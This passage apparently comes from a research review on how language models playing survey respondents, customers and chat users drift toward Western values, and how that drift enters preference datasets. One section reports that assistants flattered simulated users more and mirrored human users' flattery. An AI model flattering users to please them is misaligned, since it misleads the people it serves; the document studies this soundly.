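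Borah and colleagues compared several open base models with their post-trained versions. Llama moved furthest toward allowing the personal preference, and Qwen moved slightly in the same direction. DeepSeek and Mistral moved toward following the custom, Mistral more so. Borah and colleagues suggest that some developers emphasize helping users get what they want when training their models, while others emphasize appropriate behavior. They base this explanation on the developers' short public descriptions of the models and present it as context, not proof.

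The result is a good reason not to treat all post-training as the same. But it is only indirect evidence about drift, because people with Western values can also favor following local customs. Many Americans, for example, would tell a guest in India to wait for the host. The rates also depend heavily on the setup. The post-trained Llama allowed the personal preference in about 34% of cases in one of the study's comparisons and about 74% in another.

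### Whether safety training is to blame

Developers train assistants not to produce hateful or degrading statements. This training might stop a model from condemning homosexuality when it simulates an Iranian, even if it has learned that many Iranians condemn it. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) sorts survey questions by how often models refuse or deflect them. The most sensitive group includes questions about attitudes toward LGBTQ+ issues, religious views on morality, and gender roles.

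Simulated non-Western users also drift most on these subjects. The safety explanation would account for this, but so would ordinary Western values in the training data, because Western populations differ sharply from many others on the same subjects.

The strongest evidence for a safety effect is a limit on a model's answers that stays the same whichever country it simulates. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found such a limit on homosexuality in some of the models they tested. In Ziaei's study, every respondent GPT-4o simulated, in every country where the question was asked, answered that wife-beating is never justifiable. Real respondents averaged 2.23 in Nigeria and 3.44 in Kenya, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

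Ziaei attributes such uniform answers to training that rewards socially desirable replies. GPT-4o's results on all six questions suggest something more ordinary:

| Question | Exact matches | Spread relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of family | 89.8% | 0.03 |
| Whether wife-beating is justifiable | 79.0% | 0.00 |
| Confidence in religious institutions | 43.4% | 1.09 |
| Whether men make better political leaders | 39.1% | 1.00 |
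| Confidence in the government | 35.2% | 0.49 |
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 33.0% | 0.82 |

GPT-4o's answers lost almost all their variety on wife-beating and on the importance of family, which no safety policy covers. On each question, most people give the same answer. GPT-4o always chose 1 on wife-beating and was right 79.0% of the time, so 79.0% of the real respondents chose 1. A model predicting one person's answer would also choose 1, regardless of its safety training.

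GPT-4o's answers on whether men make better political leaders varied as much as people's, so it must sometimes have expressed unequal views of women, at least when a persona described someone with a traditional outlook. Its answers on homosexuality kept most of the variation in people's answers but were rarely exactly right. That would fit answers that are too tolerant, although these measures don't show the direction of the errors.

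Ziaei also tried different instructions on a smaller sample. When told to answer as one randomly drawn person and not to give the most typical or socially acceptable reply, GPT-4o recovered 37% of the human spread on wife-beating. When asked instead for the probability of each answer, it gave figures with 1.02 times the human spread, so it did state that some people consider wife-beating justifiable. The same request raised the spread on the importance of family from zero to twice the human level, so the increase wasn't specific to a sensitive subject.

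Safety training may still have a narrower effect, in which a model will report an offensive opinion but not voice it in a role. Forecasting prompts would then have their largest advantage over personas on sensitive questions. Refusals are a more direct sign of safety training, and Gemini refused most often in Arabic. But missing answers can have other causes, since AceGPT failed to answer even a question about happiness. Refusals were rare in Dierking and colleagues' experiment, but this doesn't rule out a safety effect, because choosing between deference and disagreement at work is hardly a sensitive subject.

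Personas and forecasts also err in the conservative direction, which would not happen if training had banned conservative views in general. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested overestimated Russians' disapproval of sex outside marriage, and simulated Indians rated religion as more important than real Indians do. Borah and colleagues compared models with people from five countries and found that GPT-5.4-mini, Llama and Qwen chose the local custom over the personal preference more often than the people did.

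None of these answers insults a protected group, so safety training could discourage condemnation of gay people without discouraging clichés about devout Indians. On present evidence, safety training could plausibly contribute to errors on homosexuality and some questions about women, but it doesn't explain drift in general well. Loosening it to make simulated Iranians more accurate about homosexuality might not improve the simulated Russians' answers, which were already too conservative.

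## Simulated users in open conversation

A survey gives a simulated user a fixed set of answers to choose from, but in a chat the user has to choose a subject, phrase its messages and prefer some replies to others. It can therefore differ from a real person in more ways, not all of which count as drift. If a simulated Jordanian writes polished paragraphs where a real one would type a hurried fragment, its style is wrong. If it follows instructions better than people do, its level of skill is wrong. If it picks a grief counsellor over family prayers when most Jordanians would want the prayers, its values are wrong. Most of the evidence from conversations concerns style and skill.

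### 530 people and their simulated counterparts

Kirk and colleagues ran PRISM-X in September 2025, two years after its 530 participants had given their preferences for the original PRISM dataset. Each participant chatted with four Llama-based assistants side by side, without knowing which was which. The four were the ordinary model, the pooled model, the individually adapted model, and a model whose prompt included a written description of the participant.

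Each participant held four rounds of conversation. One was about anything they liked, one about their values, one about emotional wellbeing, and one about something people disagree on "in your community, culture or country". After each round they ranked the four assistants and rated them from 0 to 100.

When GPT-4o played a participant, its prompt contained the person's demographic details, their description of their values, and their instructions for how an AI should behave. In one test, GPT-4o read the person's conversations and ranked the assistants. In the other, it received only the subject, held its own conversations, and ranked the assistants.

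People aren't perfectly consistent either, so Kirk and colleagues also checked how often a person's ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed. The table shows how well each method matched the person's ranking. The second column shows how many of the six possible pairs of assistants were in the same order, converted from the study's average rank correlations.

| Source of the ranking | Same favourite | Pairs in the same order |
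|---|---|---|
| Random order | 25% | 50% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| Simulated user, the person's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 79% |

The simulated users did far better for the group as a whole. Kirk and colleagues estimated each assistant's chance of ranking first, once from the human rankings and once from the simulated ones. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99 when GPT-4o judged people's conversations and 0.98 when it judged its own conversations. However, each correlation is based on only four assistants. When GPT-4o judged people's conversations, it also reversed the top two assistants, though people had ranked them almost equally.

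A simulator can recover an overall ranking without knowing anything about individuals. Among people, the estimated chances of coming first were 31%, 30%, 22% and 17%. Suppose that a simulator handed out favourites in exactly those proportions but to people at random. Its overall ranking would be perfect, and it would name the right favourite 26% of the time:

$$0.31^2+0.30^2+0.22^2+0.17^2\approx 0.26$$

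A simulator that assigned every participant the same overall ranking would do better still. By the study's estimates, it would name the right favourite about 31% of the time and put about 59% of pairs in the right order. GPT-4o's rankings after its own conversations were no better, even though it had a detailed profile of every participant. When given people's actual conversations, it gained nine percentage points on favourites but only two on pairs.

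The test in which the simulated user had its own conversations was harder, because it judged different replies from those the person had seen. A real participant might also have picked another favourite after a different conversation. GPT-4o did no better when given the person's real opening message, still matching only about 32% of favourites.

### A preference for whatever comes first

Part of the problem was the order in which GPT-4o read the conversations. The researchers shuffled the assistants, so the favourite should have appeared in each position 25% of the time.

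| Share of favourites | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Simulated user, the person's conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

The prompt for ranking people's conversations had included an instruction to GPT-4o not to let the order affect its choice. Shuffling the order cancels this bias in the overall results, which is another reason the group ranking didn't change, but it doesn't correct individual choices. If a developer always listed the reply about a grief counsellor first, simulated Jordanians might choose it because of its position, and the result would look like evidence of Western values.

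The bias also means that GPT-4o's rankings may understate how well it could infer individual preferences. Averaging its answers over several orderings might have shown this.

In other respects simulated users shared people's preferences, including those for longer, more specific and more flattering replies. Length alone explained much of the advantage of the two trained assistants, though the one adapted to individuals kept a small lead after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. The recovered ranking is therefore evidence that GPT-4o shares people's preferences in style, but it provides little evidence of whether GPT-4o would choose as they do between replies that differ in values.

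### The subjects that simulated users avoid

In open conversation, simulated users and people talked about different subjects. Simulated users accounted for most of the conversations on subjects such as work–life balance, remote work and universal basic income. Only people raised subjects such as abortion, Israel and Palestine, and immigration to Britain. People also discussed recent events that GPT-4o couldn't have learned about in training, such as the assassination of Charlie Kirk.

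Kirk and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o defaults to debates that are common in its training text, and that safety training discourages it from starting sensitive ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't distinguish between them. An up-to-date model would solve the problem with recent events, but not necessarily the other problems.

Because most participants lived in Western countries, the simulated users' failure to raise the subjects these people cared about isn't in itself drift, but it makes drift harder to detect. Abortion is one of the subjects on which models' survey answers for non-Western countries are least accurate, and simulated users who never mention it will seldom reveal whose views they hold. Their conversations will also produce few pairs of replies that disagree about values, the kind that Bhatia and colleagues found could change a model's opinions.

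Simulated users were also much more similar to one another than people were. Kirk and colleagues converted each user's messages into numerical representations of their meaning and measured the distances between them. On every topic, simulated users' messages were closer together than people's. The difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied the most.

The low temperature setting probably contributed to this. The researchers ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose its most likely words almost every time. A higher temperature would have added some variety, but not necessarily the right subjects.

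### Polite, talkative and too close to the script

GPT-5.4 scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. The averages were:

| Trait | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering or agreeing with the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating details from their own profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
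| Sounding natural | 7.28 | 2.27 |

When GPT-5.4 repeated its scoring, its scores for how natural the simulated users sounded were less consistent than its other scores, but this inconsistency is too small to explain a five-point gap.

These are differences of style, and nothing in the report suggests that they are Western. The habit of repeating the profile could still distort a simulation of a particular country. If a persona describes a woman as Jordanian and religious, she may mention her nationality and religion when she asks for help with a spreadsheet. The assistant could then bring religion into its reply, which would make the conversation look more stereotypically Jordanian than a real one. This would be overshoot even if the persona's survey answers were accurate.

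The assistants' replies to simulated users scored 1.25 points higher on stating opinions, 0.85 higher on being specific and 0.41 higher on flattery than their replies to people. A developer who collects simulated conversations therefore gets different replies from the assistants, as well as different choices between those replies from the users.

The assistant also responded differently to flattery from people and from simulated users. When a person's flattery rose by one point, the assistant's flattery in its next reply rose by about 0.15 points, but it fell by 0.08 points after the same increase from a simulated user. A company that used simulated users to test whether its chatbot and its customers encourage each other's flattery would probably miss the effect.

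GPT-4o was already an old model when the experiment was run, and Kirk and colleagues call their approach widely used but fairly naive. Developers have since trained models specifically to imitate users. The experiment is a fair test of telling a general chatbot to play someone, but not of the best simulation possible.

### No results by region

PRISM-X reports the simulated users' accuracy by subject of conversation but not by country or region, so it can't show whether GPT-4o simulated Britons better than Mexicans. This is the paper's main gap for studying drift.

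The sample would make this hard to establish anyway. The 530 participants were born in 52 countries but lived in only 32, and nearly half lived in Britain or the United States. Apart from those in Israel, only one participant lived in Asia, in Japan. Eight participants were Muslim and two were Hindu.

Outside Europe and the English-speaking countries, the largest groups lived in South Africa (44 people), Chile (33) and Mexico (24). Kirk and colleagues released their data, so anyone could calculate the accuracy for these groups. But 44 people with four rankings each provide at most 176 comparisons. At a 32% match rate, the margin of error is about plus or minus seven points, so only a large difference between South Africans and Britons would be detectable.

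### Shopping in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compares countries, but it uses τ-bench, a test that has almost nothing to do with values. In τ-bench, an AI agent handles customer service for a shop. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The agent succeeds if it makes exactly the right changes to the shop's records and gives the customer all the information they need.

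GPT-4o played the agent throughout. The customers were either GPT-4o or people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Everyone used English and followed written instructions about what to ask for. The simulated customer had no country persona, so the main experiment tests whether one generic simulated user can stand in for people from different countries.

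Seshadri and colleagues first ran the tasks five times each with the simulated customer. They then chose three tasks for each of six levels of difficulty, from those where the agent never succeeded to those where it always did. For each group of people they calculated a calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_i w_i\,\bigl|s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\bigr|$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's success rate at difficulty level *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the human conversations at that level. For example, on the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans, a gap of 30.8 points. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans, a gap of 21 points.

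The researchers also tried two changes to the simulated customer's prompt. One told it to use words like "please" and "sorry" sparingly. The other gave it a local name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. These are the results for people aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries:

| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error | Change with less politeness | Change with name and city |
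|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 | −5.0 | not tested |
| Americans, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 | −2.6 | not tested |
| Indians | 46.2% | 18.9 | −6.2 | −7.9 |
| Kenyans | 43.5% | 15.6 | −4.2 | +8.6 |
| Nigerians | 43.7% | 17.6 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

The simulated customer best matched white Americans who speak Standard American English, as one would expect if simulated users resemble Westerners. But it matched Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English as poorly as it matched Indians, which doesn't fit a simple division between Western and non-Western users.

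The differences between countries are also uncertain. The differences in the agent's success rate were not statistically significant, and Seshadri and colleagues don't report a test for the calibration errors. Each group provided only about 27 conversations per difficulty level, so even a perfect simulation would have a calibration error of around 5, because the measure counts chance deviations as errors.

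Their finding that simulated customers make hard tasks look too hard and easy ones too easy has another weakness, because they sorted the tasks by the simulated customers' own results. An agent with a one-in-five chance of succeeding at a task still has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, which would place that task at the hardest level. Real people would then seem to do surprisingly well on it, but so would the same simulated customer on a second attempt. The problem is similar for every group of people, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

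The changes to the prompt are more informative about culture. Adding an Indian name and city improved the match with Indians, but asking for less politeness, without mentioning India, improved it almost as much. Before these changes, the simulated customer used polite words in 39.2% of its turns, compared with 20.1% for Indians, 21.4% for Kenyans, 18.7% for Nigerians and 19.1% for White Americans across all ages. It therefore used polite words roughly twice as often as every group, and was no closer to White Americans than to Indians.

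Giving the simulated user a Kenyan name and city made it match Kenyans much less closely. Seshadri and colleagues saw no obvious stereotypes in these conversations, so the cause is unclear. Some of the change may be noise, since the agent's success rate varied by about six points between runs with the Kenyan persona.

Simulated customers seem to have followed their instructions better than people did. The researchers found the customer responsible for 62.2% of 45 failed conversations with people, and 40.0% of 45 with simulated customers. Real customers misread the task or left out part of the request. This difference in skill would matter to a shop in Nairobi that relied on simulated customers to predict how many real ones would get what they wanted.

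The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That difference is larger than any between the countries in the table.

### The people that models invent

In the experiment with names and cities, ChatGPT chose the names, and one large city represented each country. Developers can go further and have a model invent the whole person. Western defaults can then influence which people the model invents, before the simulated user has said anything.

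In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-20B to invent 93,312 people. The researchers started from ten variables based on the World Values Survey, such as religiosity, trust, national pride and attitudes to gender equality. Each variable had two to four levels, and the model wrote one short profile for every combination, with a name, an age, an occupation and a plausible country.

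| Country the model chose | Share of personas |
|---|---|
| United States | 17.53% |
| Poland | 8.65% |
| Mexico | 6.13% |
| Germany | 5.47% |
| Netherlands | 4.39% |
| India | 3.34% |
| China | 0.23% |
| Bangladesh | 0.14% |

The model generated more Dutch personas than Indian ones, and about 76 American personas for every Chinese one. Only about 215 of the more than 93,000 personas were Chinese.

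The researchers gave every combination of values equal weight, including some that hardly anyone holds, and the model had to find a country where each person might plausibly live. These shares therefore need not match the world's population, and they don't show what the model would do if asked for a random sample of it. Even so, it is hard to believe that so few of these combinations could describe someone in China.

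The developer's country doesn't explain the pattern. Greco and colleagues repeated the work with Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese model, and also had each persona state its continent, type of settlement and education. Qwen's personas were more concentrated in Europe than those of gpt-oss-20B, while Llama 3.1 8B's tended to be in North America.

The personas were also unusual in ways unrelated to their country. Almost 99% were between 30 and 49 years old, and more than a fifth worked in education. When gpt-oss-20B answered as the personas, at least three quarters said they had higher education.

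Greco and colleagues then had the personas answer 36 World Values Survey questions and compared the answers with those of real people from the same continent, type of settlement and level of education. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, personas of city dwellers with higher education scored 0.83 for Asia, no worse than for North America (0.83) or Europe (0.80).

This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The profiles described each person's religiosity, trust and other values, and many of the questions covered those same values. If a profile says a man is very religious, a model can answer that God is important to him without any knowledge of Asia. The comparison also pools everyone from Turkey to Japan, so it can't show whether the Chinese or Indian personas were accurate.

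The way the personas were written could make simulated users less realistic in conversation. The instructions required the model to tie each person's behaviour and life choices to the ten variables, and to mention the relevant variable in every sentence about their values. Real people's lives are less consistent. A simulated user that tends to repeat its profile, as GPT-4o did in PRISM-X, could therefore bring up religion or national pride too often.

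Developers can easily correct the choice of countries by asking for a fixed number of people from each. The panel would then have as many Bangladeshis as Americans, but the model might still make most of the Bangladeshis graduates in their thirties and forties. If such people hold more secular or liberal views than other Bangladeshis, the panel will lean toward Western answers even if the model plays each person accurately.

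## How the drift enters preference datasets

A company that wants preference data from Jordan has to find Jordanians, generate replies for them to compare, and record which ones they prefer. When simulated users make the choices instead, those choices can introduce a Western default. But a dataset can also end up with Western values when real people make every choice, because the people may come mostly from Western countries or the replies they compare may all express much the same values.

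### Where PRISM found its participants

PRISM is one of the most ambitious attempts to collect preferences from around the world. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 to describe themselves in a survey and then chat with language models. For each opening message, participants saw up to four replies from a pool of 21 models and rated them on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Many of their 75 countries supplied only a handful of people:

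| Country | Participants born there | Participants living there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 338 | 386 |
| United Kingdom | 292 | 340 |
| South Africa | 91 | 86 |
| Mexico | 69 | 67 |
| Nigeria | 19 | 0 |
| India | 9 | 0 |
| China | 4 | 0 |
| Indonesia | 3 | 0 |
| Brazil | 1 | 0 |

Nobody in the sample came from Jordan. Of the 50 participants born in the Middle East, 47 were born in Israel. All the participants spoke English, and half described themselves as non-religious. The nine people born in India all lived elsewhere, and the preferences of nine English-speaking emigrants are weak evidence of what most Indians want from a chatbot.

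The makeup of the sample depended on what the recruitment website Prolific could supply. Prolific offered census-matched samples only for Britain and the United States, with a minimum of 300 people each. For the rest of the world, Kirk and colleagues set up separate studies in 33 countries where Prolific had more than one eligible worker, and tried to give each region a similar number of places. They acknowledge that the two large samples skew the dataset toward the West. The choice is defensible, since 300 census-matched Americans can support conclusions about Americans, while 300 people spread over 60 countries would be too few to support similar conclusions about any one country.

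The mix of participants affects which model ranks best. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among people born in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among people born in Africa. However, rankings were noisy even with samples of 100 people, and only 60 participants were born in Asia. Participants also chose what to talk about. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region, so their preferences have extra weight on that subject.

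*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM to train separate reward models for individual countries. Leaving out Britain and the United States as the majority, it had enough data for only seven countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa.

An existing general-purpose reward model correctly predicted which of two replies people preferred 51.6% of the time for Mexicans and 54.5% for Chileans, barely better than chance. But it did better for South Africans (64.1%) than for Canadians (60.4%) or New Zealanders (56.6%), so the results don't divide neatly into Western and non-Western countries. The test used only about 15% of each country's participants, which for Mexico means roughly ten people.

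Recruiting annotators in the right countries doesn't fully solve the problem. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a newer dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wanted annotators who resembled each country's users of generative AI. Among the Indian annotators, 69% were men and about 82% had completed some form of higher education. The instructions were in English, so even people who compared replies in Hindi needed some English. The researchers ran a second round of recruitment to reduce the imbalance and built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance education.

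### Four replies with the same outlook

Zhang and colleagues focused mainly on the replies. One of their examples closely resembles the choice between the two condolence messages. When a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model that writes the candidates hardly ever produces the religious reply, annotators can rarely choose it, whatever their values are.

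Developers usually generate candidate replies independently, by running one model several times or several models once each. When Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four replies began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Choosing among them would reveal almost nothing about an annotator's values.

They repeated the exercise with 21 models and a set of everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a speech. They used GPT-4o to classify the values each reply expressed on the two scales of the Inglehart–Welzel map. On average, only 15% of the sets of four replies contained at least one on the traditional side, and 30% contained at least one that leaned toward survival values.

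A rough calculation shows how rare the traditional replies were. If each reply had the same independent chance *p* of being traditional, then:

$$1-(1-p)^4=0.15\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.04$$

If each reply has a 4% chance of being traditional, a developer would need about 23 replies to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one. The real number would probably be higher, because some prompts hardly ever produce one. Making the models choose their words more randomly changed the wording more than the values, and didn't reliably help.

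The method that worked was to have one model write all four replies at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply from 30% to 53%. GPT-4o now offered to talk through the task with the procrastinating user in one reply and defended slowing down in another.

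The instruction names no particular values, so the models evidently could write traditional replies but didn't by default. However, the 60% figure counts replies that GPT-4o classified as traditional, and traditional people might not recognise themselves in them. A model asked for diversity could produce a pious cliché, just as a model given a country persona can exaggerate that country's values. In Community Alignment, a single Llama model wrote all the candidates, so annotators could choose only from the range of replies it produced.

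A Llama model also wrote the dataset's 1,146 ready-made English prompts, under an instruction to avoid politics, human rights, and mental or emotional health. This instruction would probably exclude a message about a father's death, although annotators could still raise such subjects in their own prompts.

### What people in five countries chose

To see whether people wanted the missing replies, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, with four replies to each. The researchers chose three of the replies to differ in values, one from each end of a scale and a balanced one between them. The fourth was Llama's default reply. Participants read everything in their country's language, except in India, where half read in Hindi and half in English.

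About 70% of the prompts tested one of the two map scales. On these, a secular or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival-oriented one 0. Each person's average gave their position on the map. The researchers then scored the 21 models' replies to the same prompts. People's positions were spread around the middle in every country, while the models' English replies fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive quarter.

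Zhang and colleagues report that the models matched only 41% of human preference scores. To get this figure, they took the lowest model score on each of the two scales and calculated the share of people who scored at least that high on both. This may overstate the match, because a person can meet both minimums without being close to any model.

The human scores are also noisier than the size of the survey suggests. If the prompts were split evenly between the two scales, each person answered about seven per scale. The main analysis excluded choices of the default reply, which Americans picked 61% of the time, so the average American had about three choices left per scale. With so few choices, scores would vary considerably even among people with the same tastes. Someone choosing at random among the three selected replies would also score 0.5 on average, in the middle of the map. Some of the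 apparent human variety is therefore probably chance, and the 41% is a rough figure. The 15% figure doesn't have this problem because it comes only from the models' replies.

The survey also found much the same spread of preferences in all five countries, which complicates the usual account of drift. The two scales separate countries in the World Values Survey, but here they only separated people within each country. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. An Indian who rates God as very important may not want religion mentioned in a packing list. Answers to values surveys are therefore a poor guide to what people want from a chatbot on ordinary subjects.

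The countries did differ in how often people chose the default reply:

| Country | Chose Llama's default reply |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

The default suited Americans best and Indians least. Careless answering would pull every figure toward 25%, the rate expected from choosing at random among four replies. But nearly three quarters of the Indian answers would have to be random to bring 61% down to 35%, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Style or translation could explain part of it. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that a Western default exists in chatbot replies as well as in survey answers.

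In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models' replies stayed mostly on the secular, self-expressive side, though less strongly than in English, but in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival-oriented replies. One small Llama model praised civic engagement and inclusivity when it introduced Wikipedia in English, but listed practical benefits such as free access and saving time when it did so in Hindi. This may be a real change in values, or a model with weaker Hindi may write plainer text that looks survival-oriented. In either case, the shift would have little effect on a dataset like PRISM, because 99% of its comparisons are in English.

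### Training on replies that barely differ

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn traditional preferences from each kind of candidate. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three versions of the dataset, which differed only in where the replies came from. GPT-4o marked the most traditional reply in each set as the preferred one, in effect playing a population that always wants tradition. (They did the same for secular, self-expression and survival values.)

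They trained two Llama models by several methods and had GPT-4o compare the new replies with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that training made the replies no more traditional. For the larger model, the results were:

| Training method | One model, ordinary sampling | PRISM's replies from 21 models | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt only | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
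| Imitating the preferred replies | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

DPO on PRISM's original replies hardly changed the model, even though every label favoured tradition. Collecting replies from 21 models was much less useful than asking one model for varied replies. This fits the finding of Bhatia and colleagues that preference training changes a model's opinions very little when both replies in a pair take the same position.

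Zhang and colleagues overstate the contrast slightly. Some methods made progress with PRISM's replies, the best reaching a 65% win rate for survival values. Asking for diverse values also didn't improve every result. When the smaller model had only examples in its prompt, its win rate for survival values was 43% with the diverse replies and 49% with PRISM's. Because GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, the experiment measures whether a model can learn a preference from the data, not whether traditional people would like the trained model.

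### Synthetic personas as judges

Even with a good set of candidates, someone has to choose between them. Ziems and colleagues warn that using a model to choose takes power over these decisions away from the people who would have contributed data and gives it to the judge model and whoever writes its instructions.

PERSONA, a dataset of 317,200 preference pairs, shows how the drift can enter. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (*PERSONA: A Reproducible Testbed for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2024) created 1,586 fictional people from US census records and had GPT-4 fill in details such as lifestyle and personality. They took 3,868 controversial questions from PRISM. GPT-4 answered a question without knowing who had asked, then rewrote the answer to suit one persona's values. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the one the persona prefers.

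Castricato and colleagues assumed each persona's preference when they made the dataset, then checked it by having GPT-4 play the persona and compare the two replies. GPT-4 picked the rewritten reply 96% of the time. This confirms that GPT-4 can recognise a reply it has tailored to a description, but a real person who fits the description might find that reply patronising.

They also ran a check with people. Eighty Prolific workers each imitated one of 20 personas and chose between replies to ten questions. The researchers compared the majority choice for each persona with the models' choices, using Cohen's kappa:

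$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is how often two judges agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is how often they would agree by chance. GPT-4's kappa with human judges was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If both judges picked each of two options half the time, a kappa of 0.7 would mean they agreed on 85% of questions.

That is high agreement, but the workers were imitating the personas too. A worker and a model that both read "retired, rural, Baptist" may rely on the same stereotype, and the check didn't consult retired rural Baptists. It shows that GPT-4 plays a character much as other people would. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback may not match real preferences, and that models may play Americans unusually well because so much training text comes from them. A version of PERSONA for Jordan would not have that advantage.

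Different models also agreed substantially with each other when they played the same personas. But models that share a default will agree even when they are wrong. Suppose that people in some country prefer the religious reply on 65 of 100 prompts and the secular reply on the other 35. Two models both choose the religious reply on the same 15 of those 65 prompts and the secular reply on all the rest. The models agree with each other on every prompt, for a kappa of 1. They agree with the people on only 50 prompts, the 15 where both choose the religious reply and the 35 where both choose the secular one, for a kappa of 0.17. Adding another model with the same default would make the labels look more reliable without making them more accurate.

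*EVALUESTEER*, by Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), provides some evidence that judges share a default. They tested six reward models and model judges, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on pairs of replies that differed in values, style or both. When given no information about the user, the judges leaned toward secular values and long, confident replies. By the study's classification, only 29% of World Values Survey respondents combine secular and self-expression values, while 41% combine traditional and survival values.

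Each judge also received profiles of invented users, built from real survey answers. Given a full profile of about 200 statements about the user's values, plus the user's style preferences, the best judges picked the right reply less than 75% of the time. Given only the relevant statements, they were right more than 99% of the time. The second figure is so high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only the conversations on which GPT-4.1 had chosen correctly with that information. The gap still suggests that judges struggle to find the relevant details in a long profile. When values and style pointed to different replies, the judges tended to follow style.

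A simulated Jordanian user whose profile describes her as religious might still choose a secular condolence message because it is longer and more confident than the alternative. Language can matter too. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models scored replies inconsistently across languages, with some favouring English and one favouring Chinese.

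Few studies compare persona-written labels with those of people from the group portrayed. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) did so using data on hate speech about Brexit, labelled by three Muslim or migrant annotators and three annotators with a Western background. In one version of the test, the labels of a persona described as a male Muslim migrant resembled those of two Western annotators. Six annotators are too few to establish a general pattern. The study also found that models trained on persona-written labels did worse when tested on human labels.

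### A majority that flips

A persona can make a simulator much more accurate and still leave the final label wrong. Suppose that 65% of a population would prefer the religious condolence message to the secular one. With no country named, the simulator picks the religious message 15% of the time. A country persona then closes 60% of the gap:

$$15\%+0.6\times(65\%-15\%)=45\%$$

Although the error has fallen from 50 points to 20, which would look like a success in most studies, 55% of the simulated users still choose the secular message. If the developer keeps the majority's choice for each pair, the dataset records the secular message as preferred, even though most real people prefer the religious one. The persona would have to close more than 70% of the original 50-point gap for most simulated users to choose the religious message.

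The result is worse if every simulated user gives the model's most likely answer. Each has a 45% chance of choosing the religious message, so the secular one is always more likely, and the simulated share choosing the religious message falls from 45% to zero. Developers can cause this unintentionally, because a low temperature has nearly the same effect. At 0.1, the setting Kirk and colleagues used for GPT-4o in PRISM-X, a 45% chance would drop to about 12%.

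We can work out what a model would learn from these labels with the earlier formula for preference training, in which a larger *β* lets the model move further from its starting point. If the rewards fit the labels exactly, training multiplies the odds of the two replies by the odds in the labels raised to the power *β*. For a model that starts with a 15% chance of giving the religious reply and trains on the 45% labels:

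$$\text{odds after training}=\frac{0.15}{0.85}\times\left(\frac{0.45}{0.55}\right)^{\beta}$$

The table gives the model's chance of writing the religious reply after training:

| Source of the labels | Religious reply preferred | After training, *β* = 1 | After training, *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 65% | 25% | 99% |
| Simulated users whose choices vary | 45% | 13% | 2% |
| Simulated users who give the most likely answer | 0% | Toward 0% | Toward 0% |

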